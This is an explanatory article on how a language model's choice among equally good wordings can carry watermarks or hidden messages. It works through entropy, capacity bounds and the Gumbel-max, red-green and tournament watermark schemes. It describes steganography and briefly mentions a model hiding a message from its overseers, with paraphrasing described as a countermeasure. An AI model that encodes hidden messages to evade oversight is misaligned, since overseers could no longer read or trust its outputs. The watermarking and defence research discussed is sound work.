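# Competing uses of a language model's freedom among equally good outputs

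## What it means for outputs to be equally good

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, and it could answer most requests with many different texts that would serve the reader equally well. Someone who asks when a shop closes needs the right hour and does not mind whether the answer uses "closes" or "shuts". Slack is the set of outputs that would serve a request equally well. Its size in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outputs, so two equally good outputs make 1 bit of slack, four make 2 bits and a thousand make about 10. Whoever chooses among these outputs can use the choice for their own purpose without making the output worse for the reader.

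Suppose that four words in the reply "The shop closes at 6 on Saturdays, but stays open until 8 on weekdays" can each be replaced by an equally good one ("shop" by "store", "closes" by "shuts", "stays" by "remains" and "until" by "till"), and that nothing else may change. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 equally good replies, which is 4 bits of slack.

### How a model writes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. At each step the model computes a score for every token, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. After "The", it might give "shop" a probability of 0.8 and "store" 0.2, ignoring the tiny probabilities of all other tokens. In *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, Aboulalaâ (2026) warns against describing this as predicting the best next word, since the model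 outputs the whole set of probabilities and picking a word is a separate decision. A second program, the sampler, picks the token. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the reply ends. Multiplying the probabilities of the picked tokens gives the probability of the whole reply.

Before picking a token, the sampler usually adjusts the probabilities. Temperature, T, does this by dividing every score by T, which is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they again total 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the probabilities of "shop" and "store" go from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.94 and 0.06; at T = 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to some threshold such as 0.9. Aboulalaâ explains the reason for this with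 a calculation. If implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain one.

Three measures describe how spread out such probabilities are. Entropy is the average of log₂(1/p), with each outcome weighted by its probability p. An even split between "shop" and "store" has an entropy of 1 bit. The 0.8 and 0.2 split has an entropy of 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits.

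The branching factor turns entropy into an effective number of options by raising 2 to the entropy per token. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, compare it to the number of sides on a fair die. The even split has a branching factor of 2 and the uneven one 1.65. For a whole text, the entropy is first averaged over all the tokens, so the branching factor can be low even when the model has many versions to choose from. If every word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the shop reply has 16 tokens. A model that wrote all 16 versions equally often would have 4 bits of entropy, or 0.25 bits per token, and a branching factor of only 1.19. Raising 1.19 to the 16th power, once for each token, gives about 16, the number of versions.

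KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. It averages log₂(P/Q) over the outcomes, weighted by P, and is zero when P and Q are identical. The 0.8 and 0.2 split diverges from an even split by 0.28 bits. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.32 bits, so the order matters. The first stage of training minimises the divergence with the training text as P and the model as Q. This penalises the model heavily for giving almost no probability to a wording that people use, and much less for spreading its probability too widely.

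### Slack is not entropy

Suppose the model writes one of the 16 shop replies 95% of the time. The reader would still be equally happy with any of the 16, so the slack is still 4 bits. But even if the other 15 replies split the remaining 5% evenly, the entropy is only 0.48 bits, equivalent to an even choice among 1.4 replies. A model will produce the same reply 95% of the time if it independently chooses one wording 98.7% of the time at each of the four places. The gap between slack and entropy matters because a use that must leave the model's probabilities unchanged is limited to the entropy.

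Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, at temperature 1. Time can be compared with many things, but the replies fell into two visible clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". The team also gave each model 100 open-ended requests and measured how similar its 50 replies to each request were. The average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, whereas randomly paired replies scored between 0.1 and 0.2. This measure mostly tracks similarity of ideas, so the result does not show how many bits of freedom remained in the wording.

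A model can also have entropy where it has no slack. If it splits evenly between "closes at 6" and "closes at 5", it has 1 bit of entropy but no slack, because one of the answers is wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) points out that average token entropy rises in the same way whether a model is split between phrasings or between answers. An earlier paper, *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), separates the two by sampling several replies, grouping those that imply one another, and computing the entropy over the groups. The 16 shop replies would form a single group with an entropy of zero. This entropy still doesn't measure slack, because replies with different meanings can be equally good, as "red" and "green" are when a user asks for a colour of the rainbow.

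### Equally good for whom, and for what

The 16 shop replies are equally good only to a reader who doesn't care about the differences between them. A British newspaper's style editor might reject "store", which would leave eight replies, or 3 bits of freedom.

Whether outputs are equally good depends on the task as much as on the judge. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts requests into eight types according to what a user would notice as a real difference. "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?" allows no such difference, while "Name one Spanish-speaking country" allows any correct answer. A mathematical problem or proof fixes the conclusion but not the method. A joke or riddle can vary in almost every way, but a change of vocabulary hardly counts. Changing "shop" to "store" doesn't give a new joke to someone who asked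 for another one. The same 4 bits of word choice can therefore be worthless as variety but still perfectly usable by a program that reads a message from them. In a small study, 22 annotators' judgements of whether two replies really differed matched 99% of the time for questions with a single correct answer and 74% of the time for creative writing.

In *HyTER*, Dreyer and Marcu (2012) tried to count the acceptable translations of a sentence by having annotators build networks of interchangeable phrases for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences, averaging 24 words. For the Arabic sentences, one annotator's network held a median of 1.5 million English translations, about 20 bits. Pooling all the annotators' networks raised the median to 21 billion, about 34 bits, and letting the program mix phrases from different annotators raised it to 210 billion. These counts could be too high, because some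 paths through the networks were ungrammatical, or too low, because even the pooled networks often lacked the translation that an independent professional had written. Still, tens of bits for a single sentence is far more freedom than the shop reply has.

Judges may also be programs, such as the reward models that developers use to train many language models. A reward model scores replies as a stand-in for human preferences. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes 102 questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, where the seven right answers give 2.8 bits of slack. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the right answers. The leading reward models scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on this part of the test. If a reward model scores "red" above "green" for no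 reason, training against it pushes the language model towards "red", so entropy falls even though the slack does not change.

Human raters don't provide a neutral standard either. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 independent judgements for each item and found that people often disagreed about which of two decent replies was better. Two replies can tie on average even when almost every rater has a preference between them. Most measurements therefore support only the claim that two replies are equally good on average, which is weaker than the claim that they are equally good for a particular reader.

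### Whole replies and single tokens

The four choices in the shop reply are independent, so their bits add up. Often, though, choices depend on each other. A text that uses the word "colour" twice may use the British or the American spelling, but should not mix them. Each occurrence taken alone seems to offer 1 bit, but only two of the four combinations are acceptable, so the whole text offers 1 bit, whereas token-by-token counting would give 2.

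A harmless-looking token can also change everything after it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for such tokens in text from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. At each position in a finished reply, they swapped in each likely alternative token, had the model complete the text many times and recorded the final answers. Some swaps changed the final answer, though the researchers had expected most to change only the wording. When asked for the British head of state, for example, a model names Queen Elizabeth if it has just written that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it has written 2024. The effect of the year is easy to understand, but the team also found that the outcome could depend on a punctuation mark or the choice between "that" and "who".

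In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with far more samples, on 100 multiple-choice questions and two small open models. The mix of final answers held steady or drifted slowly over long stretches, then jumped at a few points. Much of the fluctuation in smaller samples had been chance. Forks are easy to spot in multiple-choice answers, and whether stories or essays behave the same way is an open question.

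High entropy at a position is a poor guide to whether the choice of token there matters. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model split between "company" and "company's", which entropy-based methods flag as a major decision although it has little effect on what follows. Two tokens are equally good only if the replies that follow from them are equally good, and checking this requires generating those replies.

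### Where the choice gets made

Training comes first and shapes the probabilities. It can leave "shop" and "store" about equally likely or make one of them very unlikely. In the models that Yang and colleagues measured, the later stages of training cut the branching factor by a factor of two to five. The sampler then picks words according to the resulting probabilities, and an editor, human or machine, can pick again afterward. If the editor redraws all four wordings in the shop reply without regard to the ones already there, no trace of the earlier choice remains.

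The sampler's random numbers come from a seed, a starting number from which a fixed formula computes all the rest, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes two common ways of turning those numbers into a token. One divides a line of length 1 into segments, each as long as one token's probability, and picks the token whose segment contains a random point. The other is the Gumbel-max method, which matters more here because several schemes for using slack build on it.

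In Gumbel-max sampling, the sampler computes a separate noise value for every token, adds it to the natural logarithm of that token's probability, and picks the token with the largest sum. The noise value is −ln(−ln U), where U is a random number between 0 and 1 computed from the seed. If U is 0.3 for "shop" and 0.9 for "store", the noise values are −0.19 and 2.25. Adding the log-probabilities, −0.22 and −1.61, gives −0.41 for "shop" and 0.64 for "store", so the sampler picks "store", even though it is less likely.

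Over many seeds, the sampler chooses each token with a frequency equal to its probability p. The token with the largest value of ln p − ln(−ln U) is also the one with the smallest value of (−ln U)/p. For each token, this second quantity is distributed like the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random at rate p. When several such alarms are running, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates. The probabilities sum to 1, so that chance is p. To apply a temperature T, the sampler divides the log-probabilities by T before adding the noise.

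This method puts all the randomness into the noise, which someone can store and reuse. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) works out which noise values would have produced a given piece of student writing, then reuses those values after altering the model's input. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use a shared seed to check whether a company is running the model it advertises. When two parties ran the same model with the same seed, over 98% of the tokens matched. The mismatches came from rounding. Different machines add long lists of numbers in different orders, which shifts the scores slightly and can change which token is chosen when two scores are nearly tied.

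How random a reply is therefore depends on what the observer knows. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the 16 shop replies, someone who knows only that has 4 bits of uncertainty about which one will appear, while someone with the model, the prompt and the seed has almost none.

The choice among equally good outputs has five main uses. A developer can watermark a text by steering its token choices so that a detector with the right key can recognise it later. Someone who controls the model or the sampler can hide a message in ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. An operator worried about hidden messages can have a second model rewrite each output, keeping the meaning but discarding anything encoded in the wording. A developer who wants variety can leave the choice random, so that people who ask the same question get different answers. A developer can also train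 the model to make the choice the same way every time, which gives it a consistent style and character.

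## Why the freedom can be counted as one limited budget

A watermark makes an output depend on a secret key, and steganography makes it depend on a message. A detector or recipient then uses the wording to infer what influenced it. But if a reply had only 16 equally likely versions, reading it can reveal at most 4 bits of information in total, however many people influenced the choice.

### The budget inequality

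Mutual information is the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average. Suppose a secret toss of a fair coin decides whether a reply uses "shop" or "store". Anyone who sees the reply learns the result of the toss, so the toss and the reply have 1 bit of mutual information. If the toss only made "shop" somewhat more likely, they would have less than 1 bit.

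X is the output, H(X) is its entropy, and H(X|K) is the average entropy that remains for someone who knows K. The mutual information of X and K is I(X;K) = H(X) − H(X|K). Swapping X and K gives the same number.

Now let two independent keys or messages, K1 and K2, influence the output. Someone who learns K1 goes from an uncertainty of H(X) to H(X|K1), a drop of I(X;K1). Learning K2 as well brings it down to H(X|K1,K2), and I(X;K2|K1) stands for this further drop. The two drops and the remainder add up to the original entropy:

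H(X) = I(X;K1) + I(X;K2|K1) + H(X|K1,K2)

The middle term is at least as large as I(X;K2). Because the two keys are independent, knowing K1 doesn't help anyone guess K2 before they see the output. Afterward, someone who knows both X and K1 is on average no more uncertain about K2 than someone who knows only X, since extra knowledge cannot increase average uncertainty. The person who holds K1 therefore learns at least as much about K2 from the output as anyone else does. Replacing the middle term by the smaller I(X;K2) gives the budget inequality:

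I(X;K1) + I(X;K2) ≤ H(X) − H(X|K1,K2) ≤ H(X)

The quantity H(X|K1,K2) is the variety left once both keys are fixed.

If a model writes the 16 shop replies equally often, H(X) is 4 bits. Suppose a watermark key determines whether the reply uses "shop" or "store", a two-bit message determines "closes" or "shuts" and "stays" or "remains", and the choice between "until" and "till" is random. The watermark uses 1 bit and the message uses 2, which leaves 1 bit of variety. A three-bit message would also determine "until" or "till", so the same key and message would always produce the same reply.

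Consistent style and paraphrasing can be counted the same way. A developer who trains the model always to write "shop" lowers H(X) itself from 4 bits to 3, before any key or message is involved. A paraphraser that redraws all four wordings has a new budget of 4 bits.

The inequality limits only the total. A 1-bit mark and a 2-bit message in a text with 400 bits of entropy are far below the limit, and neither has to interfere with the other. Two uses can also share bits, as when a hidden account number also reveals which company's model wrote the text. This is why the inequality assumes that the mark and the message are independent. If both were set by the same coin toss, both could be read from a single choice between "shop" and "store", and the sum on the left would be 2 bits although the output had only 1 bit of entropy.

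### Counting what a key reveals

An encrypted message can carry information that an outsider's count misses. Suppose the sender and the recipient share a secret coin toss as their key, and the sender writes "shop" if the message bit matches the toss and "store" if it doesn't. An outsider who sees only the word learns nothing about either the message bit or the toss on its own, so both terms on the left of the inequality are zero. The recipient, who knows the toss, learns the whole message bit, which is counted in the middle term of the first equation. That term measures what the output reveals to someone who already has the key. For encrypted messages and many watermarks, the count should therefore be made from the position of someone who holds the shared keys. The total still can't exceed H(X), because holding the keys can't increase the average uncertainty about the output.

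In *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) count information this way and come closest to a published version of the single budget. They consider a watermark that both identifies the user who generated a text and carries a further message, called the payload. They prove that the two share one total, so that "every nat spent naming the user is a nat denied to the payload" (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This trade-off is between two functions of a watermark. Weighing watermarks against style or variety extends the same arithmetic to uses that they don't discuss.

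The proof covers watermarks that change the model's probabilities only slightly. If each key changes the probabilities at each token by at most a fixed KL divergence, the total is at most that divergence multiplied by the number of tokens. A distortion-free watermark may change the probabilities drastically under any one key, even dictating every word, but the changes cancel out when averaged over keys. The total for these watermarks is at most the entropy.

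An experiment by Li and colleagues with GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, illustrates this count. They used a common kind of watermark that favours a secret quarter of the vocabulary at each step, and gave every user a different key. Each time the number of users doubles, identifying the right one takes 1 more bit. In the experiment, each doubling added about 2.3 tokens to the length at which the detector picked the right user half the time, so each token contributed about 0.43 bits. That length grew from 16 tokens with 256 users to 61 with 268 million. Detecting whether the text was watermarked at all took about 28 tokens regardless of the number of users, because that question has only two answers.

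### The most that a text can carry

Capacity is the largest number of bits that a text can carry reliably under stated limits on distortion. *Distributional Information Embedding* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out this capacity for a sender who shares a random key with the recipient. Neither the text alone nor the key alone may reveal anything about the message, and the chance of a decoding error must shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. If the sender must also leave the model's output distribution unchanged, the highest achievable rate equals the entropy of the model's output.

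The rate can't be higher because the budget limits it. The key contains no information about the message, so everything the recipient learns about the message must come from the text, which carries at most H(X) bits. Fano's inequality, a standard result, extends the argument to recipients who occasionally make mistakes.

To show that a sender can reach this rate, He and colleagues use the fact that nearly all the probability of a long random text is spread over a set of roughly equally likely sequences. If each token has H bits of entropy, T tokens give about 2^(T × H) such sequences. The sender numbers them and uses the key to shuffle which number stands for which message.

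In the example with 16 replies, numbered from 0 to 15, the sender and the recipient share a random key between 0 and 15. To send a message, also a number between 0 and 15, the sender adds it to the key, subtracts 16 if the sum is over 15, and writes the reply with the resulting number. With a key of 9 and a message of 12, the sum is 21, so the sender writes reply 5. The recipient subtracts 9 from 5, gets −4, and adds 16 to recover 12. Whatever the message, the random key makes all 16 replies equally likely, just as they were without a message. Each reply carries the full 4 bits.

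The 2025 proof treats tokens as independent draws from one distribution, which describes language poorly. In *Fundamental Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) extend it to sources whose tokens depend on each other, provided that the source's statistics don't change over time and that a single long sample is representative of the whole source. Real text meets these conditions only approximately. He, Liu and colleagues also point out that the distortion-free limit is the same one earlier theorists found for steganography without noise or interference. A company hiding an account number in its outputs and a model hiding a message from its overseers would therefore face the same limit.

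Reaching the ceiling requires a recipient who knows the model's probabilities. A watermark detector often has only the text and a key. Gilani, Vithana and colleagues (2026), in *ArcMark*, calculated the capacity for such a detector in a simple case, where the model is evenly split at every step between two tokens drawn at random from a very large vocabulary. Each choice has 1 bit of entropy, but the capacity is only about 0.28 bits. One way to reach this capacity is to use the key and the message to rank the whole vocabulary, then always write the higher-ranked of the two tokens. The text shows the detector which token was chosen but not which was rejected, so the detector can infer only that the chosen token probably ranks high.

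The model writes tokens, but the recipient sees only letters. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "mistrust", which can be a single token or "mis" followed by "trust". If a model writes it each way half the time, the choice adds 1 bit to the entropy of the token sequence, but the recipient can't recover that bit because the printed word is the same. The entropy of the tokens equals the entropy of the visible string plus the uncertainty about the tokens that remains once the string is known. Someone who receives plain text can use only the first part, so the limit for a scheme that preserves the model's probabilities is the entropy of the visible string.

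### The shortest text that can carry a reliable mark

A watermark detector must rarely flag text that the model didn't write. Nobody knows in advance what people will write, so the false-positive rate must stay at or below some limit α for every possible text. This means that for any given text, at most a fraction α of the possible keys may lead the detector to flag it.

Suppose the model writes a particular text with probability p. The chance that the model writes that text and the detector flags it is at most p. It is also at most α, because only a fraction α of keys flag that text. The total chance of detecting a marked output is therefore at most the sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of p and α.

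If the model chooses evenly among N texts, that sum is N × α, up to a maximum of 1. Reliable detection therefore requires N to be at least 1/α, or at least log₂(1/α) bits of entropy. For one false alarm in a million, that is 19.9 bits. A text with 1 bit of entropy per token needs about 20 tokens, and one with 0.25 bits per token, like the shop reply, needs about 80. The shop reply has only 16 versions, so its detection rate at this false-alarm rate is at most 16 in a million.

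Carrying a message adds the message's length to the number of bits a detector needs. To recover a 32-bit account number and keep false positives to one in a million, a detector needs about 52 bits, 32 for the number and about 20 for the false-positive rate. In the example of the numbered replies, suppose the sender uses only messages 0 to 3 and the detector counts only those results as marked. The message then has 2 bits, and an unmarked reply has a 4 in 16 chance of looking marked. The reply's other 2 bits keep the false-positive rate down to a quarter.

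The detection limit comes from a 2025 paper by He and colleagues, which also proposed a scheme meant to reach it at any length. *Optimal Multi-bit Generative Watermarking Schemes Under Worst-Case False-Alarm Constraints* (Huang, Tian and Narayanan, 2026) showed that this scheme is invalid in general and presented two that do reach the limit. Both need a table of every possible sequence when applied to whole texts, which is impractical for long ones. They can also run token by token, but nobody has shown that this is optimal for the text as a whole.

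Average entropy can be misleading when some of a model's outputs are much more random than others. Li and colleagues describe a source that half the time repeats one symbol forever and half the time produces fair coin flips. It averages half a bit per symbol, but the constant sequences are the same under every key, so they can't be traced to a user however long they are. In the extreme case, where a model always gives the same answer, no detector can do better than chance at finding a distortion-free mark in its output, as Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*.

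Practical schemes need much more text than the minimum. A false-positive rate of 1% requires only 6.6 bits, but in tests on three open models, Gilani and colleagues reached near-perfect detection at that rate only with 150 or more tokens. The gap is similar for embedded messages. *StealthInk* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) put 24-bit messages into 300 tokens, or 0.08 bits per token, and recovered 92% of the bits. If the errors were independent, all 24 bits would be correct only about 14% of the time.

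Some of the extra length comes from the detection rule. A simple detector accepts any key that would have produced the text, and a predictable text matches many keys by chance. Li and colleagues found that this detector therefore needs about 1.6 times as many tokens to guarantee a given false-positive rate as one that also checks how improbable the text was. The ratio was nearly the same for all three small models they measured, which suggests it depends more on the language than on the model.

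### Getting more capacity by accepting distortion

A sender who is willing to change the model's probabilities can go beyond its entropy. He and colleagues prove that the rate can be no higher than the largest entropy per token found in any source within the permitted KL divergence of the model. For tokens drawn independently, the best way to raise the entropy is to raise the temperature. This is how it works for the choice between "shop" and "store":

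| Probabilities of "shop" and "store" | Entropy | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.2 (original) | 0.72 bits | 0 |
| 0.67 and 0.33 (temperature 2) | 0.92 bits | 0.07 bits |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (very high temperature) | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |

The first 0.20 bits of extra capacity add 0.07 bits of divergence, and the last 0.08 bits add another 0.25. Greater divergence makes the alteration easier to detect. An observer without the key who knows both the normal and the altered probabilities can compare how well each set fits a series of choices. With each choice, the evidence for the altered probabilities grows on average by the KL divergence. Reaching odds of a million to one takes about 280 such choices at temperature 2, but about 60 with an even split.

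The model's output distribution can be distorted much further. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could carry 15.6 bits per token by choosing among all of them evenly, but the text would be gibberish. If the output has to stay as good as before, the capacity can't exceed the slack, because a choice among 16 acceptable replies has at most 4 bits of entropy. For the model that writes one shop reply 95% of the time, making all 16 equally likely would raise the capacity from 0.48 bits to 4. The new distribution would have a KL divergence of 3.72 bits from the original, but the replies would be just as good for the reader.

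However, KL divergence doesn't measure whether a change is harmful. Suppose a shop closes at 6, and the model is as likely to write "closes at 5" as "shuts at 6". Shifting probability to either reply increases the KL divergence by the same amount, though only the first gives the customer a closing time that is an hour too early. A sender who wants to use the slack without harming the reader therefore needs another way to check which replies are equally good.

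## The case for using it to mark AI text

A watermark uses the choice among equally good wordings to show where a text came from. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) illustrates this with the words "The weather today was cold and". A reader rarely minds whether "grey" or "overcast" comes next, so the sampler for Anthropic's Claude models normally chooses between them with a random number. With the watermark on, the sampler computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The text reads the same, but someone with the key can later check how well the word choices match the key.

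### What a mark is for

The main purpose is provenance, or establishing where a text came from. Some detection software works without a key and looks for verbal habits, such as AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly", but people can have the same habits. Someone writing without the key can match a watermark's pattern only by chance, and the detector's designer can calculate how often that will happen. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a watermark from Meta, reports a test on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages in which the false-positive rate never exceeded the rate set for the detector.

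Developers also want to trace misuse. *Watermarking Techniques for Large Language Models* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) suggests using marks to identify the model behind a fraud bot, for example. Jiang and colleagues designed their StealthInk watermark to carry details such as the user's identity, the time and which model wrote the text. The marks that large companies now use reveal much less. Anthropic says its mark contains nothing about the user, and OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds a mark. Someone who receives a marked scam message could learn which company's model wrote it, but not which user asked for it.

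Developers can also use the mark to detect when another developer has trained a model on their model's outputs, which is called distillation, because the new model can pick up traces of the mark.

For years, companies had a commercial reason not to mark text. Willison (2024), a software developer, cited an OpenAI survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. He concluded that marking would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping cheats, who could switch to an unmarked model.

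### What the law requires and who marks text

The European Union has since made marking a legal duty. Since August 2, 2026, its AI Act has required providers to make generated text detectable by machine, except for very short text, according to the Australian publication Information Age. Systems launched before that date get a transition period. A Code of Practice sets out how to comply, and its roughly 190 signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code calls for detection tools that are free to users, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Providers must also forbid users to remove the marks, according to *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff. A May 2026 study for the European Commission found existing techniques promising on criteria such as how well a mark survives editing and how hard it is to forge.

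As of December 2026, Anthropic marks text from its supported models worldwide, because it has no lasting way to limit marking to one region. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to the current Claude Fable 5.2. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the temperature or similar settings. So far, only approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers, can use the detector. InfoQ (2026) reported that Google has built its watermark, SynthID-Text, into its Gemini models.

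OpenAI has moved more cautiously. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (October 5) describes text marking as an early technology with significant limitations. Rijo (2026) gives the details in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. The company said it would mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex for users in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere, customers who build on its models can turn the mark on. With the false-positive rate set at 1%, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and 95% of 400-token ones, but it did much worse on mathematics. Rewording a passage removes much of the mark.

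A detected mark shows that a model chose the words, but it doesn't show who had the ideas. If someone writes an essay in French and has Claude translate it, the English version carries a mark because Claude chose every English word. If Claude only corrects the spelling, there may be too few changes for a detector to find a mark.

### Red-green lists

The same example illustrates all three of the best-known mechanisms. Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "overcast" 0.3 and "cloudy" 0.2. The entropy is 1.49 bits.

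Red-green lists date from 2023 and gave rise to a large family of schemes. At each step, the key and the preceding text determine a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The sampler then favours green tokens by using new probabilities q in place of the model's probabilities p:

q is proportional to p × exp(δg)

Here g is 1 for green tokens and 0 for red ones, and δ sets the strength of the mark. Setting δ = 2 multiplies a green token's probability by 7.39 before rescaling. If "overcast" is green and the other two words are red, the weights become 0.5 for "grey", 2.22 for "overcast" and 0.2 for "cloudy". Rescaling gives probabilities of 0.17, 0.76 and 0.07. The lists change with the preceding words, so "overcast" has no lasting advantage.

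The detector needs only the text and the key to rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green at each step, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7. A text with 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts.

Red-green marks change the model's probabilities even when averaged over keys. Averaged over the eight ways to colour the three words, the probability of "grey" falls from 0.50 to 0.46 and that of "cloudy" rises from 0.20 to 0.23. Less likely words therefore appear somewhat more often than they would without the mark.

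### Gumbel-max sampling with a secret key

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed a mark without this bias while working at OpenAI in 2022. He never published a paper on it, but in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* he recalls it as the first proposal he knows of for watermarking a language model. It uses the Gumbel-max sampling described earlier, which preserves the model's probabilities on average, with the key and the last few tokens in place of the seed.

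A fixed formula computes a number U between 0 and 1 for each candidate token from the key, the last few tokens and the candidate itself. These numbers look random to anyone without the key. The sampler picks the token with the largest value of U^(1/p), where p is the token's probability. This is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and picking the largest result. If "grey", "overcast" and "cloudy" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and U values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the results are 0.36, 0.70 and 0.01, so the sampler picks "overcast".

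The detector recomputes U for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − U), which is large when U is close to 1, so it doesn't need the model's probabilities. "Overcast" contributes 2.30. In unmarked text the average is 1 per token, because the writer's choices have nothing to do with U. The average is higher in marked text, where the chosen tokens tend to have high values of U. For the three weather words it is 1.78. A hundred such choices would score about 178 in a marked text, compared with about 100 in an unmarked one, where the standard deviation is 10.

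With a fixed key, as with a fixed seed, the same prompt always produces the same reply. The method can also get stuck repeating itself, because when the same few words recur within a reply, U takes the same values again and the sampler tends to repeat its earlier choice. One remedy is to use ordinary random numbers whenever a sequence of words recurs.

### Tournament sampling

Google DeepMind published SynthID-Text in 2024, and Claude's watermark is a version of it. Aaronson traces the method back to his own scheme. SynthID-Text replaces the single draw with a knockout tournament among candidate tokens.

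In a two-round tournament, the sampler draws four entries from the model's probabilities, with repeats allowed. Suppose it draws "grey", "overcast", "grey" and "cloudy". The key and the preceding words determine whether each word gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. If only "overcast" has a 1 in the first round, it beats the first "grey". The second "grey" ties with "cloudy" and goes through on a coin toss. If "overcast" has a 1 in the second round and "grey" has a 0, "overcast" wins and becomes the next word.

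The sampler can get the same result without drawing any entries. In each round, it multiplies a word's probability by 1 + g − G, where g is the word's 0 or 1 and G is the total probability of all the words with a 1. In the first round G is 0.3. The probability of "overcast" rises to 0.3 × 1.7 = 0.51, while "grey" falls to 0.35 and "cloudy" to 0.14. In the second round G is 0.65, and the probabilities become 0.69 for "overcast", 0.12 for "grey" and 0.19 for "cloudy". Since every word is as likely to get a 1 as a 0, g − G averages zero over all keys, so the average probabilities match the model's original ones.

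To score a text, the detector recomputes the 0s and 1s for each token and averages them. Unmarked text should average 0.5. In this example, the two entries in a first-round match for marked text are different words 62% of the time. The winner then has a 1 unless both words have a 0, so it has a 1 three-quarters of the time instead of half. The first-round average is therefore 0.5 + 0.62 × 0.25, or about 0.66. Later rounds add less because earlier ones have already narrowed the choice.

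### Why every mark needs entropy

Now suppose the model is writing a shop's closing time and gives "6" a probability of 0.99 and "5" a probability of 0.01. The table compares the average score per token for the closing time with the average for the weather words.

| Mechanism | Unmarked text | Marked, three weather words | Marked, "6" or "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green lists, δ = 2 (share of green tokens) | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
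| Gumbel-max (average of −ln(1 − U)) | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.05 |
| Tournament (first-round average) | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.505 |

If a model gives "6" a 99% probability, Gumbel-max and tournament sampling preserve that probability, so the key hardly affects which token is written. A hundred such tokens would score about 105 with Gumbel-max, well within the range of unmarked text. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can follow "Principia". Code leaves little room for a mark for the same reason, although its comments still offer some choice.

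A red-green mark can override the model's choice of word, which may mislead the reader. If a closing time is 6, but "5" is green and "6" is red, the chance that the model gives the wrong time rises from 1% to 7%. A stronger mark would raise it further.

Better design can't remove the limit on distortion-free marks. *TextSeal2* (2026) proves that the evidence such a mark leaves in a token, measured as a KL divergence, can't exceed the entropy that fixing the key removes from the choice of token. This is the budget inequality applied to one token at a time. OpenAI's scheme, textGrain, is built around the same quantity. It divides the vocabulary into blocks and ties the choice of block to the key, but caps that tie at a set fraction of the entropy and leaves the rest random (*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, 2026). *TextSeal2* offers a similar setting, with values that remove about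 30%, 50% or 70% of a token's entropy.

### Predicting the harm from a biased mark

How much a biased mark damages a text depends on how often it favours tokens to which the model gives a low probability. *Watermarkability* (Deng, Seif and Xie, 2026) measures this by how far the model's probabilities must move, in KL divergence, to give the set of tokens favoured at a step a total probability of at least 0.99. The average over many steps is called the watermarkability cost. In the examples above, the divergence is 1.6 bits for a mark that favours "overcast", zero for one that favours "6", which already has a probability of 0.99, and 6.5 bits for one that favours "5".

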